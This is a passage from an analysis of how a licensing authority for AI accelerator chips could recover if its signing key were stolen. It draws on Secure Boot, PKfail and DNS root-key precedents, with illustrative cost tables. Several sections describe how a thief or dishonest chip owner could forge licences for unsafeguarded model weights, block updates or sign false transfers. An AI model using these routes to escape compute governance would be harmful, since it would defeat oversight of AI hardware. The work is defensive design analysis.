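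Suppose every chip in the example fleet trusts the Example Licensing Authority's key directly, and a thief copies that key on 1 March 2027. The thief can now:

1. License any weights. The thief puts the hash of a model without safeguards in a licence and signs it, and the chips accept it.
2. License any chip for any period. A forged licence can leave out the list of targets and last until 2050.
3. Backdate licences. If a forged licence starts on 1 January, chips can't use its date to tell it from a genuine one.
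4. Sign false revocation lists. If the authority's latest list is number 41, the thief can sign an empty list with the number one million. A chip that accepts it will reject the authority's list 42 as out of date.

An authority whose signing key has been stolen can't recover by signing more messages with it. It could withdraw a forged licence by serial number, but the thief can give the next forgery the serial number of a genuine licence, so that withdrawing it also stops a legitimate customer's model. Chips can still safely obey one message signed with the stolen key, an instruction to stop trusting that key, because the instruction is right even if the thief sent it. But a chip that obeys it has no issuer left, and it can't safely accept a replacement key signed with the stolen one, because the thief could sign a replacement too.

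Farrell and colleagues say that an issuer that detects such a theft must revoke every attribute certificate it has issued. They warn that rebuilding afterwards "will be problematic" and advise issuers to prevent theft by using tamper-resistant hardware and dividing duties among staff.

The authority might not detect the theft of its key, because a forged licence can stay inside one private data centre. Chips could require every licence to come with a receipt from a public log, similar to Sigstore's log of signed models. A thief without the log's key would then have to publish each forgery in the log, where the authority could look for licences it hadn't issued. Chips would need a second trusted key to check the log's receipts.

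### A formula for the cost

The total cost of re-keying is roughly

*C* = *N*(*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃) + *R* + *D* + *U*

where *N* is the number of chips. The shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the chips that owners can update remotely, those that need a visit from a technician, and those that nobody can update and somebody has to replace. Each *c* is the cost per chip in that group. *R* is the cost of reissuing licences, *D* is the cost of downtime, and *U* is the harm from unauthorised use before each chip changes.

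The following figures for the fleet of five million are illustrative:

| Group | Share | Chips | Cost per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote update | 90% | 4,500,000 | $5 | $22.5 million |
| Site visit | 9% | 450,000 | $200 | $90 million |
| Replacement | 1% | 50,000 | $30,000 | $1.5 billion |

The total cost is about $1.61 billion, and 93% of it comes from the 1% of chips that need replacing. Making remote updates free would save only $22.5 million, while halving the number of chips that need replacing would save nearly $750 million.

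Some existing hardware would fall into the last group. Intel's Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware against a hash that the manufacturer burns into the hardware. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, explains that nobody can change this hash, so computers remain vulnerable years after the matching private key leaks.

The authority could save $1.5 billion by leaving the 50,000 chips as they are. But each copy of the 1 TiB model needs eight chips, so those 50,000 could run 6,250 copies of an unlicensed version.

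Reissuing licences is cheap by comparison. At 1,000 signatures per second, the authority could sign five million separate licences in about 83 minutes. If the thief had been inside its systems and could have added false approvals, checking its records would take longer. If the authority had licensed 2,000 models and checking each one cost $5,000, *R* would be about $10 million.

Downtime and unauthorised use depend on how long each chip waits for the new key. If the average delay is 7 days for a remote update, 45 days for a visit and 180 days for a replacement, the fleet would spend about 61 million chip-days without the new key. Each of those days adds to *D* if the chip is idle, or may add to *U* if it keeps running with the old key. If an hour on a chip is worth $2, keeping them all idle would cost $2.9 billion, more than the updates and replacements together.

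The authority would therefore probably let honest customers keep running their chips. It would have to keep signing licences with the stolen key for chips that don't have the new key yet, and those chips would also accept the thief's licences. Most of the 61 million chip-days would still be harmless, because most owners don't want forged licences. The few owners who do would account for nearly all of *U*.

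### Owners who prefer the old key

An owner who wants to run unlicensed weights gains from the theft, because chips with the old key will run anything the thief signs. The update would end that, but the owner can block the network connection, turn away the technician, or claim that the chips broke years ago. Chips that still had the old key might even sell for more than updated ones.

Short licences pressure only honest owners to update their chips. Once the authority stops signing with the old key, an honest owner such as a hospital has to update before its current licence runs out, but a dishonest owner can get the next licence from whoever stole that key.

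Firmware that expires is more promising, because the chip's manufacturer signs it with a key other than the issuer's. If each version works for a year and the next one contains the issuer's new key, an owner who refuses the update can use forged licences for at most a year before the chip stops working. This requires rollback protection and a clock that the owner can't set back.

At the prices above, updating every chip that can accept an update would also cost $112.5 million a year, even if nobody ever stole a key. The manufacturer could instead sign a short renewal message each month, which a technician could deliver to isolated sites along with the revocation list. After a theft, the manufacturer would renew only firmware that contains the new key. But if it went bankrupt or a government ordered it to stop signing renewals, every chip would fail within a month.

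### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Owners in the largest real cases mostly had good reasons to cooperate. Secure Boot is a PC feature that checks signatures on the software that runs before the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes Secure Boot's hierarchy of keys. The Platform Key is at the top and usually belongs to the computer's manufacturer. Key Enrollment Keys are below it, and anyone who holds one can change the lists of signatures that the computer accepts and rejects.

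Microsoft issued its certificates for this system in 2011, and they began to expire in June 2026. The replacement was planned and did not follow a leak. The new certificates date from 2023, three years before the first old ones expired. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio (2025), the expiry affects all Windows systems released since 2012, except the Copilot+ PCs of 2025.

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that most devices will get the new certificates automatically, but some may also need a firmware update. Notebookcheck reports that if the firmware can't store the new certificates, Windows can attempt the change and leave the computer in what Microsoft calls a degraded state. Computers running Windows 10 without extended support won't get the certificates, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks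 of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*. There appears to be no public count of the computers left without the new certificates.

A computer that misses the deadline still starts normally, but Microsoft says it can no longer receive security fixes for the software that runs before Windows. That's a reasonable compromise for a PC, whose owner wants the protection but also needs the machine to keep working. The same policy would be useless against an accelerator owner who wants to keep the old key, because the chip would go on accepting forged licences.

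### The PKfail leak

PKfail shows what happens when a key leaks and nobody has prepared a replacement. The firmware company American Megatrends (AMI) generated Platform Keys for testing, but computer makers shipped products that still contained them. In July 2024, Binarly's *PKFail* disclosed that hundreds of products used these test keys and that the private half of one had leaked, affecting millions of devices. An attacker with that private key can bypass Secure Boot and run malicious software before the operating system starts.

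Slides from the security conference LABScon (2024) give the timeline. In January 2023, someone created a public repository containing the key on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The Internet Archive had a copy by April. The owner deleted the repository in May, and AMI had the remaining copies on GitHub taken down in June. Manufacturers were still releasing firmware with the key in 2024. The public disclosure came a year and a half after the key appeared on GitHub.

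The problem was also much older than this leak. Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found an untrusted Platform Key in more than 10% of them, according to Candid.Technology. The earliest affected image was from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024.

After the disclosure, Binarly offered a free tool for checking firmware. Binarly (2024) reports that by September 2024 people had uploaded 10,095 different images, of which 791 (7.8%) contained an untrusted key. Binarly's own figure of 8.5% seems to come from dividing by the 9,304 images without such a key instead of the total. The affected devices included medical equipment, cash machines and voting machines. Sarvepalli (2024) records that Fujitsu also confirmed the flaw in its data-centre servers.

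These numbers count firmware versions, not computers, and the people who uploaded the firmware weren't a random sample, so the numbers don't show how many devices still trust a leaked key. Each manufacturer had to release its own firmware update, although Microsoft and its partners also published a tool for replacing the Platform Key, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws.

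The delay is probably the most worrying part for a licensing authority. AMI evidently knew in June 2023 that its key was public, since it had the copies removed, but removing copies doesn't change the key inside a computer. Chip makers would need to have instructions for re-keying in place before a theft, including who can order it and who pays for it.

### The DNS root key

The closest precedent for changing one trust anchor everywhere is changing the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Computers called resolvers look up the names, and many of them check signatures on the answers, starting from a stored public key for the DNS root. A resolver that has only the wrong key rejects genuine answers.

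Nobody is known to have stolen this key. Its operators replace it because "planned maintenance is safer than emergency replacement", according to SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), a presentation to South Asian network operators. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) announced the latest key in July 2024, with nearly two years of standby planned before its first use.

*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes how both changes of the root key have gone. The operators planned the first for October 2017, but postponed it by a year because they couldn't tell how many resolvers were ready. Some resolvers reported keys that had never existed for the root. Others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, perhaps because several machines shared an address. The operators used the extra year to contact software developers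 who had forgotten to add the new key.

In the second change, up to 5% of the resolvers that sent reports still lacked the new key about 500 days after its publication. About 3.5% still trusted the original key, which the operators had revoked in 2019.

The new key replaced the old one on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS, announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The German newsletter Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports no major disruption, but mentions an administrator whose emails got stuck because older servers could no longer look up signed domains, and a user whose router firmware contained only the old key.

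If 5% of the example fleet lagged in the same way, 250,000 chips would still lack the new key after 500 days. The comparison is rough, because the reports came from a sample of resolvers and an accelerator's maker has more control over its product. The authority could also count its chips more accurately if each signed its report with a factory key. But a resolver that misses the change stops working properly, so its operator has a strong reason to fix it, while the thief's customers would have a strong reason to avoid the new key. The cost formula therefore looks optimistic in assuming that owners will let technicians update all but 1% of the chips.

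### An offline root above short-lived keys

The authority can make a full re-keying much less likely by signing licences with an issuing key instead of the root key. The chips would store the root's public key. The root's private key would stay offline in a safe, and the authority would take it out once a month to certify a new issuing key.

If a thief steals the issuing key, the root stops certifying it and certifies a new one. The chips reject the stolen key when its certificate expires, or sooner if they receive a revocation list signed by the root. The authority has to reissue the licences that the stolen key signed, but nobody has to visit a data centre. Backdating a forged licence doesn't help the thief, because the chip also checks today's date against the issuing key's certificate.

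This fits RFC 5755 well, because a licence identifies its issuer by name. The issuer can change its key every month and keep the same name, as long as the root belongs to a separate certificate authority.

If we guess that the chance of theft is 2% a year for a key on a networked server and 0.1% for the root, the expected cost of updating and replacing chips falls from about $32 million a year to $1.6 million. A theft of the root would still cost $1.61 billion, so the authority also needs a way to replace the root.

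### Spare keys in the chip

A manufacturer can build several public keys into each chip and leave all but the first unused. If the private key matching the first is stolen, an order signed with the second private key makes the chip blow a fuse so that it can never trust the first key again.

The order to retire a stolen key must not come from that key. If the first key could retire the others, a thief who stole it could retire all the spares and leave the chip with only the stolen key. Each key should therefore be able to retire only the keys before it. A thief who stole an unused spare could still retire the key in use, so the spares need equally good protection.

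A 32-byte hash of a public key takes up 256 fuses, so four keys would need 1,024, probably more than existing chips have to spare. A new chip could store the hashes in read-only memory and use one fuse per key to mark it as retired. Or it could store a single hash of the whole list of keys, and the authority would supply the list with each certificate.

If a spare key let technicians update 50,000 chips for $200 each instead of replacing them, it would save $1.49 billion after a theft. If the chips last five years and the chance of theft is 2% a year, there's about a 10% chance of needing the spare, so it would be worth nearly $29 per chip. Adding a few hashes to a new design should cost far less than that.

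Looking after the private halves for years is harder. The DNS operators created a root key in 2023 but had to retire it unused, because the manufacturer had ended support for the security modules that protected it. Changing to another manufacturer's modules meant generating a different key. A spare key already built into five million chips can't be replaced as easily.

The signature algorithm could also become obsolete. Domain Brief reports a plan to generate the next DNS root key in 2027 with a different algorithm, ECDSA, and to phase out the current RSA key in 2029. ETSI warns that hardware optimised for today's public-key methods is unlikely to be optimised for quantum-resistant ones. This was a problem for its radios, which ETSI (2017) expected to last for decades. In an accelerator, at least one spare key should use a different algorithm from the main key, even if its signatures take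 longer to check.

### Splitting the root key

With a threshold signature scheme, no single theft gives anyone the whole root key. Petrie suggests that chips could require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds, which would mean five out of seven.

If a thief steals one member's share, the members can jointly compute new shares of the same private key and destroy their old ones. The stolen share doesn't work with the new ones. The public key stays the same, so the chips need no update. If the members do this every month as a precaution, a thief has to steal five shares within the same month.

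Splitting the key also guards against accidents, since if two members lose their shares, the other five can still sign. Losing three shares would be as bad as losing an ordinary key, and every chip would need a new trust anchor even if nobody had stolen anything.

However, as with any quorum, the members might share a weakness, such as a flaw in a security module they all use. A thief could also trick five members into signing a certificate for the wrong issuing key, without stealing any shares. Each member should therefore use its own equipment, ideally from a different manufacturer, to check what it signs.

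### Automatic updates under RFC 5011

Most resolvers learn a new DNS root key without anyone's help, through a procedure called RFC 5011. Slides from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, explain the steps:

1. The operators publish the new key in a list of keys, and the current key signs the list.
2. Each resolver watches the new key for 30 days and then starts to trust it.
3. The new key takes over the signing. The old key stays on the list.
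4. The operators mark the old key as revoked, and resolvers stop trusting it.
5. The operators remove the old key from the list.

The latest key was published on 11 January 2025, and the 30 days ended on 10 February. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027, so the whole process takes two years. A similar process would suit planned key changes in accelerators, because it could reach most of the fleet without site visits.

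A thief who steals the current key can use the same procedure to sign a list containing a new key of their own. The 30-day wait is meant to keep resolvers from accepting that new key. If a resolver receives a validly signed list without the thief's key during the wait, it starts the wait again. The real operators also have time to notice the attack and revoke the stolen key, as long as resolvers already trust another key that the thief doesn't have.

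This protection works only if the real list reaches the resolver. A chip's owner controls what reaches the chip, and can send it the thief's list for 30 days while blocking the authority's. The chip would then trust the thief's key permanently, even after the authority retired the stolen key. Using RFC 5011 unmodified could therefore make it harder to recover from a theft.

A safer version would require two signatures on any list that introduces a key. One could be made with the current root key and the other with a spare key kept in a different organisation's safe. A thief with only the root key couldn't add another, however long the owner waited.

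### Putting the issuer's key in the firmware

Petrie's compute licences need no separate procedure for changing the regulator's key, because the public key is part of the chip's firmware. To replace it, the manufacturer releases firmware with a new key and raises the chip's rollback counter. The manufacturer signs the firmware, so someone who steals the regulator's key can't forge this update.

The manufacturer's key then becomes the one that must not leak. A thief could use it to sign firmware that skips the licence check, and so wouldn't need to forge licences for individual models. Petrie points out that an attacker could also get an employee of the manufacturer to add a backdoor. PKfail shows that hardware companies don't always manage keys well.

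Still, this design doesn't create a new weakness. If the licence check is in the firmware, anyone with the manufacturer's key can already remove the check, wherever the issuer's key is stored. Putting the issuer's key under the manufacturer's at least makes the issuer's key easy to replace if it is stolen from the issuer. The manufacturer needs spare keys of its own, and may already have some. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists "key revocation" among the chip's security features.

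The arrangement also gives the manufacturer political power. The manufacturer can replace the issuer with one of its own choosing, or refuse to install a new issuer that a government has appointed. If that is unacceptable, the firmware could require any update that changes the issuer's key to carry a second signature from the issuers' quorum. This would let the quorum block a bad replacement, but a thief who controlled the quorum's key could use the same power to prevent a legitimate replacement.

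### Could a thief sign ETSI's transfer document?

ETSI's design for radios lets one authority formally hand a device to another, for example when a manufacturer sells part of its business. The current authority signs a Transfer of Authority Document, which is an attribute certificate like the weight licence. It identifies the current authority as issuer and the new one as holder, and gives the time of the change. It also contains two of the new authority's public-key certificates, one for secure communication with the device and the other for checking later signatures.

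The current authority must sign a transfer with its "Asset Signature Key", so a thief with that key could sign a valid transfer to any authority they choose. If the device accepts transfer documents only over an authenticated connection, the thief might also need the communication key, but someone who has broken into the authority may well have both.

A transfer signed by a thief could be worse than forged licences. Once the device accepts it, only the new authority can sign the next transfer, so the legitimate authority is locked out. If the thief and the legitimate authority both sign transfers on the same day, the device accepts whichever arrives first. An owner who has bought the thief's help can easily make sure that the thief's does.

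ETSI makes transfers visible by having the device log them in protected storage and by marking the device's declaration of conformity as modified. ETSI also wants the market surveillance authority and other official bodies to have assurance that any transfer is legitimate. These bodies might notice a false transfer, but the specification doesn't require their signature before the device accepts it.

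For accelerators, the document would be useful for an orderly handover between issuers. It would be much safer if it were countersigned by a body that the current authority doesn't control. Thales's tickets, which can also replace an administrator's certificate, have the same weakness if someone steals the old administrator's key.

### What a combined design would cost

The authority could combine several of these measures. The chips would trust a root split among seven members, which would certify a new issuing key every month. They would also store a spare root belonging to a different organisation. At the illustrative prices above, the costs of updating or replacing chips would be:

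| Stolen key | Change needed | Cost of changing the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly issuing key | New issuing key and new licences | None |
| One share of the root | New shares for all seven members | None |
| The whole root | Every chip switches to the spare | $122.5 million |
| Manufacturer's firmware key | A new firmware key in every chip | $122.5 million with a built-in spare, up to $1.61 billion without one |

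The $122.5 million covers 4.5 million remote updates and 500,000 site visits, and assumes that every owner cooperates. In case some refuse, the spare root's organisation could sign a monthly renewal that every chip needs to keep running. If the main root were stolen, the organisation would use attestation to check which chips had retired the stolen key, and renew only those. An owner who refused the update could use forged licences for a month at most, unless the owner also tampered with the chip or its clock.

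A monthly renewal gives the organisation that keeps the spare key a lot of power, because it could stop five million chips. Signing renewals every month would also put its key in regular use, making the key easier to steal. A separate renewal key, certified by the spare root, would let the spare stay in the safe.
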